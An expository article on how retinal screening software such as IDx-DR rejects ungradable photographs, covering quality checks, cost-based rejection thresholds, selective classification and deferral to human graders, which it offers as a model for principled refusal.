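# Ungradable-image rejection in clinical AI screening as a model for principled refusal

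## What it means for a screening image to be ungradable

An ungradable image is a medical image whose quality is too poor to support a screening result. Such images are a routine problem for software that screens photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage from diabetes. When a photograph is too poor, the software reports insufficient image quality instead of whether disease is present. This is called rejection. General-purpose AI models, such as chatbots, also receive questions without enough information to answer them. Clinical rejection may offer a pattern for those models, since it is a working example of a machine declining to answer in that situation, with published counts of how often it does so.

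### Screening for diabetic retinopathy

Screening means testing people who seem healthy to find those who may have a disease. The British government's guide *NHS screening explained* compares the test to a sieve. Most people pass through, meaning they have a low chance of having the condition, and those left in the sieve are offered further investigation. Screening always makes some errors, and *The pros and cons of screening* (2021), another British government guide, explains how they do harm. A false negative wrongly reassures someone who has the disease, while a false positive needlessly worries someone who doesn't have it and may lead to invasive tests or treatment.

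Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina from high blood sugar. Small vessels in the retina bulge, bleed and leak, and in the advanced form the eye grows abnormal new ones. According to a 2026 review in Retinal Physician, a trade journal for eye specialists, 589 million people had diabetes in 2024, and an estimated 30% of people with diabetes have retinopathy. The disease is a good target for screening because many people notice nothing even when it already threatens their sight, and treatment can often prevent vision loss if it starts in time. England launched a national screening programme in 2003, and by 2009–10 retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among working-age adults there, for the first time in at least five decades.

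Countries differ in whom they screen and how often. England's programme invites everyone with diabetes from the age of 12, every two years if their last two tests found no retinopathy and more often otherwise, according to its overview page, *Diabetic eye screening*. The United States has no national programme. The American Diabetes Association's *Retinopathy, Neuropathy, and Foot Care* (2026) recommends a full eye examination at diagnosis for adults with type 2 diabetes and five years after the disease begins for adults with type 1. After that, it recommends an examination every one to two years for people with healthy eyes and well-controlled blood sugar, and at least once a year for anyone with retinopathy.

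A diabetic eye screening appointment in England takes about half an hour. NHS England's *Your guide to diabetic eye screening* tells patients to expect a letter chart, eye drops and a camera with a bright flash. The drops widen, or dilate, the pupil to give the camera a clearer view of the retina. They can also blur the patient's sight for up to six hours, during which driving is unsafe, so cameras that work without drops have some appeal.

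*Taking good retinal images for DR screening* (Tench-Norbal, 2023) describes a good photograph as one clear enough to show the macula (the central patch of the retina, which sees fine detail), the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the blood vessels. The photographer commonly takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the macula and one on the disc. The person reading them looks for bulging vessels, spots of blood and fatty deposits. The earliest of these signs are tiny, so a slightly blurred picture can be useless for screening even though anyone could tell it shows an eye.

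### Who reads the photographs

In England, trained graders read the images. The programme's *Diabetic eye screening pathway requirements* (2025) provide for primary, secondary and arbitration grading, so up to three people may look at one patient's images. Software can take over the first reading. In the British evaluations described in Retinal Physician, human graders reviewed every case the software flagged and a random 10% of the cases it cleared. Scotland has used this kind of automated triage since 2011.

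Autonomous software gives the patient a result without an eye specialist first looking at the retinal photographs. The first such system was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized in 2018. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it in ten primary care practices, where existing staff with four hours of training took the photographs. Two more systems, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, have since received FDA clearance. The American Diabetes Association accepts FDA-approved software as a reader of retinal photographs, alongside eye care professionals and trained technicians, but says that patients whose photographs are of unacceptable quality still need an in-person examination.

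Ungradable images are a more serious problem when no human grader looks at them. A grader can see at once that a grey, blurred image is ungradable, but software built only to sort images into diseased and healthy will still put it in one of those categories. An autonomous system therefore needs a way to decline. IDx-DR uses a separate quality-check algorithm to test whether the photographs are good enough for the disease algorithm to use.

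The result is a system with three possible outputs. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), a copy of the summary that the manufacturer filed with the FDA, lists them:

- more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional;
- more than mild diabetic retinopathy not detected: rescreen in 12 months;
- insufficient image quality.

Referral, in the first line, means sending the patient to a specialist, and retinopathy serious enough to warrant it is called referable. AEYE-DS, from a different company, has the same three outcomes. The list gives the clinic an instruction with each of the two disease results but none with the third. England's guide for patients makes a similar distinction, although people read the images there. It describes three types of result, all about the state of the eye, and says in a separate sentence that the programme may call patients back if it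 does not get a clear result.

### Right results, wrong results and no result

The IDx-DR trial shows how the three outputs work in practice. Independent experts graded a second, better set of photographs of the same patients, and the trial treated their grades as the correct answers. They completed the grading for 852 people.

| IDx-DR output | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
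| Disease detected | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Disease not detected | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 | 33 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test flags. Leaving aside the bottom row, IDx-DR flagged 173 of 198, or 87%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the test clears, here 556 of 621, or 90%. ("Healthy" here includes people with mild retinopathy.) The trial's headline specificity is slightly higher, at 90.7%, because Abràmoff and colleagues corrected for how they recruited participants.

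Prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease, affects how likely a positive result is to be correct. It was 24% in this trial, partly because the researchers sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar to have enough diseased eyes to measure sensitivity. Of the 238 patients IDx-DR flagged, 73% had the disease. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report higher sensitivity and specificity for AEYE-DS in its main trial, 93% and 91%. Yet only 60% of the patients it flagged had the disease, because prevalence there was 12.3% and there were many more healthy people to flag by mistake for each diseased person.

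The bottom row shows the 33 patients whose photographs the software rejected, who are not included in the sensitivity and specificity calculated above. Ten of them had the disease. If the software had cleared all 33, those ten would have been sent home and told to come back in a year. If it had flagged all 33, it would have sent 23 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Either policy would have given every patient a result, but the results for these 33 would not have been based on their photographs.

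### Why images fail

There is no natural threshold at which a photograph becomes ungradable, so somebody has to set one. Ireland's national programme counts an image as adequate if at least an estimated 85% of the retina is clearly visible, and graders may combine the clear parts of several photographs to reach that figure (Brennan, Kelly and colleagues, 2024, *Addressing Technical Failures in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*). If the images still fall short, they grade them U, for ungradable, and the patient is then examined with a slit lamp, a microscope for looking into the eye.

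"Ungradable" can also describe an eye or a whole patient, and figures for the three are easy to mix up. In a Liberian study, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), 26.7% of photographs were ungradable. After the researchers excluded people whose eye conditions prevented a usable photograph, 11.7% of the remaining participants had no gradable eye.

Brennan and colleagues sort the causes into two groups. One is faulty capture. The picture may be out of focus, show the wrong part of the retina, or show too little of it. Dust, fingerprints, eyelashes and droplets of saliva on the lens leave marks that can hide the vessels. According to Tench-Norbal, a bright room can also leave the centre of the image overexposed and its edges dark. Clinics can reduce these faults, which come from equipment or technique. In an Irish audit of 250 failures from five months between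 2019 and 2021, marks from the camera lens contributed to 46% of the failures in the first month and 4% in the last, after the programme had begun servicing its cameras more often.

The other causes lie with the patient. A cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, obscures the camera's view of the retina, and refocusing does not help. The Irish auditors found cataracts in 52% of the failures and could not tell in another 23%, so the true share may well be higher. Small pupils let in too little light and make the image dark and blurred. About a third of the audited patients had pupils that were too small, even though the programme normally uses drops to widen them. Movement during the exposure also blurs the image.

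The groups overlap. A small pupil is a problem with the patient rather than the photography, but stronger drops may open it, and a good photographer can steady a restless patient or hold up a drooping eyelid. The distinction is still useful because it gives some idea of whether to try again. A second photograph may well correct a focusing error, but it will probably fail again if the patient has a dense cataract.

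Several of the patient causes are linked to diabetes. Brennan and colleagues note that people with diabetes are up to five times as likely as others to develop cataracts, and tend to get them younger. Years of diabetes also damage the nerves that control the pupil, which makes it harder to dilate. So the people most at risk of retinopathy are also more likely to have ungradable images.

An ungradable result describes the image and does not indicate whether the eye is diseased. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema*, a study of a telemedicine programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives, reports on 799 patients who had a full eye examination within a year of an ungradable result. Of these, 2.6% had the advanced form of retinopathy and 2.9% had swelling at the macula. The study concluded that sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among these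 patients, although milder retinopathy might be.

### Two reasons for not answering

Abstention is when a model declines to give an answer, whatever the reason. A principled refusal is an abstention that follows a stated criterion, gives the reason, offers a next step, and is included in a count of refusals. Without that count, a system could turn away every difficult patient and report excellent accuracy on the rest.

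IDx-DR's third output meets most of this definition. The quality check applies a criterion fixed in advance, the output includes the reason, and the trial counted the patients who got no result. It falls short on the next step, which is not in the list of outputs. The clinic has to supply it, for instance by following the American Diabetes Association's advice to examine the patient in person.

A refusal that meets all four conditions can rest either on insufficient evidence or on the harm an answer would do. If a stranger asks a pharmacist how much of a common drug would kill a person, the pharmacist may know the exact figure and decline because of what the stranger might do with it. A grader looking at a retina through a dense cataract declines because they can't see enough to know the answer.

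The grader also considers harm, since a wrong guess could falsely reassure someone who is going blind. The pharmacist, however, is worried that a correct answer could do harm. The two grounds for refusal can be told apart by asking whether better evidence would remove them. More information about the drug would make the pharmacist's answer more accurate but no safer to give, and the same is true of a chatbot that declines to explain how to build a weapon. But a chatbot that declines to identify a mushroom from a blurred photograph, like retinal screening software that rejects an image, would give an answer if the picture were clear enough.

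## How software checks whether an image can be read

In the report on their trial, Abràmoff and colleagues describe how IDx-DR checks photographs before its disease algorithm reads them.

### IDx-DR's quality check

The operator takes the usual macular and disc photographs of each eye, each covering a 45-degree field, and submits all four to the software.

The quality check consists of several independent detectors. One checks the area of retina in view, and others check focus, colour balance and exposure. Within seconds the operator sees whether the photographs are good enough and, if not, whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality. If the camera pointed at the wrong part of the retina, the operator can aim it again, whereas a dark or blurred picture may need refocusing or a wider pupil. If the photographs still fail after several retakes and eye drops, the patient's result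 is "insufficient image quality".

If all four photographs pass, the disease algorithm runs. It has separate detectors for bulging vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their findings into one result for the patient.

An outside firm locked the whole system before the trial began in January 2017, so the company could not adjust any thresholds once results came in. The company has since released newer versions, and its 2022 filing for version 2.3 still lists insufficient image quality as one of the three outputs. The source code is not public, so a clinic can't look up how much blur the quality check allows.

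### A written standard

England's programme, where people judge the photographs, publishes its standard. The guidance on image quality in *Diabetic eye screening*, updated in March 2026, applies to an "image-set", meaning all the photographs of one eye. A set is adequate if it meets these conditions:

- in the macular photograph, the centre of the fovea (the small pit in the middle of the macula) is more than two disc diameters from the edge, and third-generation vessels are visible within the macula;
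- in the disc photograph, the whole optic disc is more than two disc diameters from the edge, and fine vessels are visible on its surface.

A disc diameter is the width of the optic disc, so distances in every photograph can be measured against the disc itself. Third-generation vessels are the small branches that appear after a main vessel has divided twice. The distances show whether the camera was pointed the right way, and the visibility of the vessels shows whether the picture is clear.

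The screener applies the standard while the patient is still at the camera. Graders can later overrule the screener, and under the guidance they should mark a set of images as adequate only if they are confident that it is.

Software could apply the same standard by locating the fovea and disc, measuring the distances and looking for the vessels. But according to *EFIQA* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, 2026), most of the leading methods use a learned classifier, which derives its standard from labelled examples. A written standard is easier to inspect and change. A grader can name the condition a photograph fails, and the screening programme can revise the standard by editing a line. A learned classifier usually returns only a score or a category, and changing its standard requires new labels.

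The written standard still depends on judgement, because two graders can disagree about whether a vessel is visible. Simple formulas are a poor substitute. *Retinograd-AI* (Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' verdicts on retinal images with a common signal-to-noise measure. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was only 0.25. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested a blur score on magnified photographs of skin and found that a threshold that removed 83% of the blurred images also removed 37% of the good ones.

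### Training a classifier on human labels

To train a quality classifier, developers collect images and have people label each one as gradable or ungradable. They then adjust a neural network until its outputs match the labels, and test it on images it has not seen.

Naik and colleagues had three experts label the quality of autofluorescence images, which record the retina's faint glow under blue light, from patients with inherited eye diseases. The experts divided 2,445 images between them. To pass, an image needed a clear optic disc, main vessels visible along more than three-quarters of their length, and no shadow over the fovea. All three experts labelled another 133 images so that the researchers could measure disagreement. The average kappa between the experts was 0.69, and the researchers used the majority vote as the correct label for these images.

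The network matched that vote on 91% of the 133 images, and its kappa with the graders was also 0.69. But a program that accepted every image would have matched the vote on 84%, because the experts accepted 112 of them. The network accepted four of the 21 images that the experts rejected.

In *Deep learning from "passive feeding" to "selective eating" of real-world data*, a senior specialist ruled on 679 disputed images out of 40,562 and accepted about two-thirds of them. A classifier trained on such labels partly reproduces that one specialist's judgment of borderline images.

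A larger difficulty is that quality depends on what the photograph is for. Wang and colleagues point out that screening for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, needs a well-exposed optic disc but can tolerate a dark macula. Screening for age-related macular degeneration needs a clear macula. Datasets also grade quality on different scales. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) notes that EyeQ, a widely used public dataset, has three levels, while most others have two. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer from a classifier trained on EyeQ has to decide whether to accept or reject images in the middle level, "usable".

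In *The German National Cohort*, Roa, Beuse and colleagues (2026) ran four open-source quality classifiers on photographs from 48,460 people. For the two classifiers trained on EyeQ, they counted photographs rated "usable" as gradable. The third scores each photograph from 0 to 1 and accepts scores of 0.25 or higher. The fourth rates the macula, disc and vessels separately, and the researchers required all three to be better than borderline. A photograph could therefore pass one classifier and fail another even if both worked correctly.

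The seven methods that Wang and colleagues compared put between 85% and 90% of EyeQ photographs in the right category. Results varied more on other datasets. AutoMorph, one of the classifiers trained on EyeQ, had a balanced accuracy of 87% on one outside dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good images accepted and the share of bad images rejected. On another dataset AutoMorph scored 50%, no better than chance. Its scores there match those of a program that accepts every photograph, including all 69 bad ones.

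Wang and colleagues' own method, EFIQA, uses no quality labels during training. The researchers take maps of the blood vessels in good photographs, hide parts of each map, and train a network to fill in the missing vessels. Given a new photograph, the network adds vessels where the picture doesn't show them, and those patches mark the poor-quality areas. A second network learns to find such patches directly from the photograph. EFIQA's balanced accuracy averaged 91% over three outside datasets, against 89% for the next best method. The researchers still needed human labels to set the point at which a photograph fails, which they fitted to each dataset. They did not adjust AutoMorph's verdicts in this way, so the comparison somewhat favours EFIQA.

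EFIQA's map shows the operator where the picture is poor. In *Quality assessment of colour fundus and fluorescein angiography images using deep learning*, König, Seeböck and colleagues (2022) took a different approach to explaining image quality, training their network on separate labels for contrast, focus, illumination, and shadow and reflection. Retinograd-AI can't provide reasons for its rejections, which makes it less useful to a photographer deciding what to do next.

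### Quality software on its own

A quality check can also be a separate product. In December 2020 the FDA cleared one from VisionQuest Biomedical that checks photographs after the camera takes them and before a person or program reads them. Innolitics' *Image Quality Analyzer (IQA)* (2020) reproduces the company's summary. The software measures bright crescents, shadows and blur, compares each with a preset threshold, and labels the photograph adequate or inadequate within five seconds. The operator can overrule it and save a photograph labeled inadequate. A log records the three measurements and the operator's decision, so a clinic can later check how often staff overrode the software and on what kinds of image.

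The software does not check which part of the retina a photograph shows, and it leaves the operator to judge whether there are enough good photographs. A sharp photograph of the wrong area could pass, though it would fail the English standard.

In the company's bench test, the software labelled 347 of 348 photographs correctly. Research classifiers are much less accurate on EyeQ, which suggests that the company's test photographs were easier to sort. The company did no clinical testing.

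### Broken files, wrong pictures and poor pictures

Poor quality is only one reason why software may be unable to read an image. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Chambers (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, evaluated eight commercial systems on images from a London screening programme. Their supplement separates three kinds of image that software cannot assess:

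- **Technical failure:** the software could not process the image, for example because the file was corrupt or the computer ran out of memory.
- **Invalid:** the image is not a retinal photograph, or is one of the wrong type, such as a close-up of the optic disc.
- **Ungradable:** the image is a retinal photograph of the right type, but its quality is too poor, for example because of a dense cataract.

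After a technical failure, the clinic may only need to run the same file again, and a new photograph would not help. If the image is ungradable, the clinic needs to take another photograph or use another kind of examination.

Screeners often take invalid images deliberately. When a cataract blocks the view, the English guidance tells them to photograph the front of the eye as well, to record why the retinal pictures are inadequate. That photograph may be sharp, but software that treated it as a failed retinal photograph could reject a patient because the screener had followed the guidance. Rudnicka and colleagues therefore specified that the software should leave out invalid images when it works out a patient's result.

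Telling whether an image shows a retina is much easier than judging the quality of a retinal image. *Automated image curation in diabetic retinopathy screening using deep learning* describes classifiers for both tasks, developed on British images and tested again on images from Portugal and Paraguay. The measure was the area under the curve, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. For telling retinal images from others, it was 1.000 on both the British and the foreign images. For gradability, it fell from 0.985 on the British images to 0.918 on the foreign ones.

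### From image to patient

A patient has several photographs but needs one result, so the system also needs a rule for combining verdicts. IDx-DR requires all four photographs to pass.

The London evaluation had to allow for extra photographs. Its roughly 201,000 screening visits produced about 1.17 million images, or nearly six per visit, although the standard set is four. Under its rule, a patient is ungradable if any photograph of the disc or macula fails and there is no good photograph of the same field in the same eye. For example, if a patient blinks during the photograph of the left macula and the screener takes a second one that is sharp, the patient can still get a disease result. A sharp photograph of the left disc or the right macula would not be enough, because neither shows the missing part of the retina.

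A patient is also ungradable if there are too few images. Everyone with only one eye could have been counted as ungradable under this rule, so the researchers flagged those patients in the file lists.

The rule for disease is more lenient, because signs of retinopathy in one photograph are enough for a result of "disease indicated". A negative result requires that no photograph of either eye show any. A patient with visible disease in one eye and an unreadable photograph of the other therefore fits two categories. This overlap did not affect the evaluation's accuracy figures, because both categories counted as a positive test. The patient-level result also merges ungradable images with technical failures, so a clinic that sees only this result can't tell whether the problem was a cataract or a corrupt file.

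How far extra photographs can make up for an ungradable one depends on the disease. *AIROGS* (de Vente, Vermeer and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest for glaucoma screening software that used photographs from 500 American sites. Operators had taken three photographs of each eye, and graders saw the next one only if they had judged the last ungradable. One gradable photograph was enough to assess the eye because most signs of glaucoma appear on or around the optic disc.

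### Why confidence is not a quality check

A disease classifier usually produces a probability, and developers can set it to give no result when that probability is close to 50%. This method, called confidence-based abstention, does not replace a check of the image's quality. The probability reflects only how confident the classifier is in its answer, and that confidence can be high even for an image that would fail a quality check.

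A grading system can give a confident answer from a faulty photograph. *DR|GRADUATE* (2019) describes a system that grades retinopathy and gives each grade an uncertainty between 0 and 1. In one dataset, uncertainty averaged 0.75 for bad photographs and 0.30 for good ones, and it rose when the researchers artificially blurred images. Uncertainty is therefore some guide to image quality. But lowering the contrast had no clear effect on it, probably because the training had included images with altered brightness and contrast. The system also mistook dust on the camera lens for early retinopathy, and these errors tended to have low uncertainty, so a threshold on uncertainty would have let them through.

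A good photograph can also produce an uncertain answer, because the disease is hard to classify. *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* describes a system that refers uncertain cases to a specialist. It referred 48% of the images in a set that included early and ambiguous disease. Retaking a good photograph would not make the disease less ambiguous, so the patient needs a more skilled reader or a different test.

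Confidence scores also need correction before anyone can rely on them. *CalibCause* (Sulman, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) found that its retinopathy models were overconfident, with confidence differing from accuracy by 17 to 27 percentage points on average. A standard adjustment cut the gap to about three points. When one model then skipped the 20% of images on which it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest was 92%, up from 87% on the full set. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of measuring uncertainty on more than 242,000 photographs covering three eye diseases. No method was best throughout, and methods that ran a model dozens of times on each image did not consistently beat a confidence score from a single run.

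CalibCause also has a quality score, but uses it to adjust the grading instead of rejecting images. Sulman and colleagues chose this approach because rejecting images may exclude the patients who most need referral. They cite a dataset in which the share of images showing referable retinopathy rose from 29% to 82% as quality fell. The score was meant to help decide which parts of the network most influenced the grade, but the researchers found no evidence that it did.

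The AIROGS contest is the closest thing to an experiment comparing quality checks with confidence. The organisers supplied about 101,000 training photographs, all gradable, and tested the entries on 11,290 others, of which 1,554 were ungradable. Each entry had to score every photograph for ungradability as well as for glaucoma. Some teams used the glaucoma model's uncertainty to score ungradability. One declared a photograph ungradable whenever the probability of glaucoma was between 10% and 90%, and another measured the disagreement among twelve networks. Other teams used software to detect the optic disc and treated a photograph as suspect if the software found none.

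The three teams best at spotting ungradable photographs all relied on finding the disc. De Vente and colleagues concluded that methods based on medical knowledge seemed to work better than general ones. The disc detector's output is a confidence score, but it is also a kind of quality check because it concerns whether the necessary anatomy is visible.

The teams also differed in their networks and in how they set thresholds, so the contest was not a controlled comparison. One team that relied on the glaucoma model's uncertainty came fourth for agreement with the human graders, apparently because it had chosen its threshold well. The rules kept teams from training an ordinary quality classifier on photographs that experts had rejected, which may be one reason the software still did worse than the experts. The experts caught 95% of the ungradable photographs while wrongly rejecting 3% of the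 gradable ones. At the same rate of wrong rejections, the team that best ranked photographs by ungradability caught 90%.

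## Where to set the threshold for rejecting an image

Developers have to choose the quality or confidence score at which the software rejects an image. A stricter threshold lets through fewer wrong results but leaves more patients without any result. Developers can assign a penalty to every outcome, including rejection, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected penalty. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest on the subject.

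### Chow's rule

Under Chow's rule, the software answers only if the expected cost of its best answer is lower than the cost of rejecting. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form, in which the software rejects an image x when

E[ℓ(Y, h(x))] ≥ c

Here h(x) is the software's answer, Y is the patient's true condition, and ℓ is the loss from giving that answer when the true condition is Y. E is the average over the possible values of Y, weighted by their probabilities given the image, and c is the loss from rejecting the image.

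The rule is simplest when both kinds of error carry a penalty of 1 and rejecting an image carries a penalty of c. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the software should report disease if p is above 1 − c, report no disease if p is below c, and reject anything in between. If c is 0.2, it rejects images with probabilities between 20% and 80%. Outside that range the exact probability doesn't matter, so 88% and 96% both lead to a report of disease.

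Errors in screening do not cost the same. As *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out, missing sight-threatening retinopathy has irreversible consequences, while a false positive leads only to a follow-up examination. Suppose that a missed case costs 50, a needless referral costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs r. (The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.) Clearing a patient then has an expected cost of 50p, and referring the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p. The software should pick the cheaper of the two unless both cost more than r:

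reject if min(50p, 1 − p) > r

At r = 0.4, the screening system clears patients whose probability of disease is below 0.4/50, or 0.8%. It refers those above 1 − 0.4, or 60%, and rejects the images of the rest.

| Cost of a rejection (r) | Clear if p is below | Refer if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 30% |
| 0.98 or more | about 2% | about 2% |

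In the last row, rejecting an image is never better than answering. Clearing and referring have the same expected loss when p is 1/51, or about 2%, where each is about 0.98. The better of the two never has a higher expected loss than this, so a rejection with a loss of 0.98 or more never improves on it.

The range of probabilities in which the software rejects an image is also centred far from 50%. At r = 0.4, it rejects the image of a patient with a 5% probability of disease, which most classifiers would treat as a confident negative. Withholding results only when the probability is close to 50% makes sense if false positives and false negatives are about equally harmful, but in screening they are not.

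### What a rejection costs

The value of r depends on what the clinic does after a rejection. If it refers every rejected patient to a specialist, a rejection is as bad as a needless referral, so r is 1. This is above the limit of 0.98, so there is no benefit in rejecting anyone. Rejection becomes another kind of positive result, although the specialist can still see from the label that the software did not find disease.

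*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) shows the same thing with real data. Mardhani tested a classifier on 366 retinal photographs, 154 of which showed referable disease. When the classifier deferred the 73 photographs it was least sure of, it missed no disease in the remaining 293. Lowering the threshold for referral also eliminated missed cases, but it produced 67 false positives. Mardhani concludes that deferral kept specificity much higher.

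That specificity excludes the deferred photographs. The published figures imply 14 false positives among the 293, and 48 healthy eyes among the 73 deferred. If the deferred patients went to the same specialist as the flagged ones, 62 healthy people would see the specialist instead of 67. Deferral is clearly better only if something cheaper than a specialist appointment, such as having a grader look at the photograph, can settle the uncertain cases.

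A second photograph costs even less if the patient is still at the camera. Suppose a retake costs 0.05 and succeeds 75% of the time, and the clinic refers the patient, at a cost of 1, if it fails. Ignoring errors on the new photograph, the first rejection costs 0.05 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.30, so the software should reject whenever p is between 0.6% and 70%. With a dense cataract, a retake might succeed only 10% of the time, which raises the cost to 0.95 and narrows the range to 1.9% to 5%. The best threshold therefore depends on why the photograph failed and whether the operator has already tried again.

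Rejections and wrong answers may have different consequences for developers than for patients. Worst-case counting scores every rejected patient as an error, so a rejection lowers the software's measured accuracy as much as a wrong answer does, even if retaking the image would have taken only a minute.

### Coverage and selective risk

Someone has to set the penalty for each action. Five clinicians contributed to the decision rules in *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026), a study of how to turn a classifier's output into clinical actions. For a patient with melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, the penalty is 10 for routine follow-up, 4 for referral to a dermatologist, 1 for a biopsy and 0 for the urgent specialist pathway. These penalties reflect the clinicians' preferences among the actions, and another panel could reasonably choose different ones.

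Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, argue that meaningful costs are often hard to work out at all, and give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They describe the trade-off without costs instead. In their notation, f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x, and g(x) is 1 if the software gives that answer and 0 if it rejects the image. Then

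coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

E is now the average over all images, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying by g(x) removes rejected images from the error count, and dividing by coverage gives the error rate among the images that remain.

In the IDx-DR trial, the software gave a result for 819 of 852 patients, a coverage of 96%. It was wrong about 90 of them, a selective risk of 11%. This figure counts the 25 missed cases and the 65 needless referrals equally. If a missed case is instead as bad as 50 needless referrals, the errors are equivalent to 1,315 needless referrals, while referring all 819 patients would have produced only 621. The software is better than referring everyone only if a missed case is less than about 22 times as bad as a needless referral. It would compare better in an ordinary clinic,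 because the trial deliberately recruited people likely to have the disease, but the weight given to a missed case can decide whether the software is worth using.

The risk-coverage curve shows selective risk at every possible coverage. When the software answers everything, its selective risk is the ordinary error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that software can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting every input. Between these extremes, a good confidence score makes the error rate fall steadily as the software rejects more images. The score only has to rank the images correctly, whereas Chow's rule requires actual probabilities.

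*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. Developers can set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. A clinic with few specialist appointments might prefer to set a minimum coverage, since that limits how many patients it has to send elsewhere.

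Geifman and El-Yaniv devised an algorithm that sets the rejection threshold from a target error rate. The user chooses the target and a small probability of exceeding it. The algorithm sorts labelled images by the classifier's confidence and tries a series of thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted images and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. It searches for the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping this upper bound below the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, they set a target of 1%. The classifier accepted 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong.

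Jebeli and colleagues measured the share of photographs their models could classify while keeping the error rate on those photographs (the selective risk) at or below 5%. The best result was 60.8% for glaucoma but only 6.0% for diabetic retinopathy, so a clinic that insisted on that error rate would need another reader for 94% of its retinopathy photographs. The glaucoma result came from averaging the model's predictions over 20 altered copies of each photograph, which made selective prediction worse for retinopathy. The researchers trained only the last layer of each network, and fully trained systems might do better.

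### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 5% of the patients given a 5% probability of disease have it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that exact probabilities are never available in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

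In tests by Jebeli and colleagues, the basic models' calibration error ranged from 4.5 to 16.5 percentage points for retinopathy and from 26 to 35 points for age-related macular degeneration. These are averages over the whole scale, but the worked example clears patients only below 0.8%, where an error of even one point would change the decision.

Poor images make the problem worse. A completely black photograph contains no information about the retina, so an ideal classifier would output the prevalence of the disease in the screened population, which was 12.3% in the AEYE-DS trial. The expected loss would be 6.2 for clearing the patient and 0.88 for referring them. Both exceed r = 0.4, so the rule would reject the photograph. With perfect probabilities, the software would therefore reject unreadable images in this example without a separate quality check.

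Classifiers can't be relied on to reject faulty photographs, because they may be confident about them. In an example from Jebeli and colleagues, a model for macular degeneration confidently recommended referral even though the fovea was partly hidden.

Even with perfect probabilities, the rule would not always reject an unreadable image. If only one in 200 people screened had the disease, the black photograph would get a disease probability of 0.5%. Clearing the patient would then have an expected loss of 0.25, less than that of a rejection, so the rule would issue a negative result without any evidence from the eye. That may minimise the average loss, but the patient would reasonably assume that someone or something had examined the photograph. A quality check adds a separate requirement that any disease result come from a readable image.

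Thresholds also fail when the images come from a new source. Mardhani took the classifier that had missed no diseased eyes after deferring 20% of the photographs and ran it on a different dataset. It missed 616 of 844 diseased eyes, and it still missed 519 after deferring the 20% of photographs it was least certain about. A model trained on the second dataset missed 129 before deferral and 72 after.

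Sourav, Miti and Mony (2026), in *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation*, found a similar problem with a glaucoma threshold. They set it to clear 90% of healthy eyes in photographs from Bangladesh, but it cleared only 26% in a dataset from a different camera. This threshold was for disease rather than rejection, but both depend on the same scores.

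A model's confidence may rank images poorly even without a change of camera. *Picking the Right Image to Classify* (2026) studied patients with several photographs of a skin condition, some classified correctly and some not. The model's confidence was higher for a correctly classified photograph than for an incorrectly classified one only 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset, when chance would be 50%.

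### Deferring to a person

A rejection also assumes that whoever receives the case can do better than the software. Learning to defer is a method that builds this into the threshold. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, describe a second model, the rejector, that learns from examples when to use the software's answer and when to pass the case to a human expert. In its simplest form, it should defer when

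e_human(x) + d < e_software(x)

where e_human(x) and e_software(x) are the chances that each reader is wrong about image x, and d is the cost of using the expert's time, measured on the same scale as an error.

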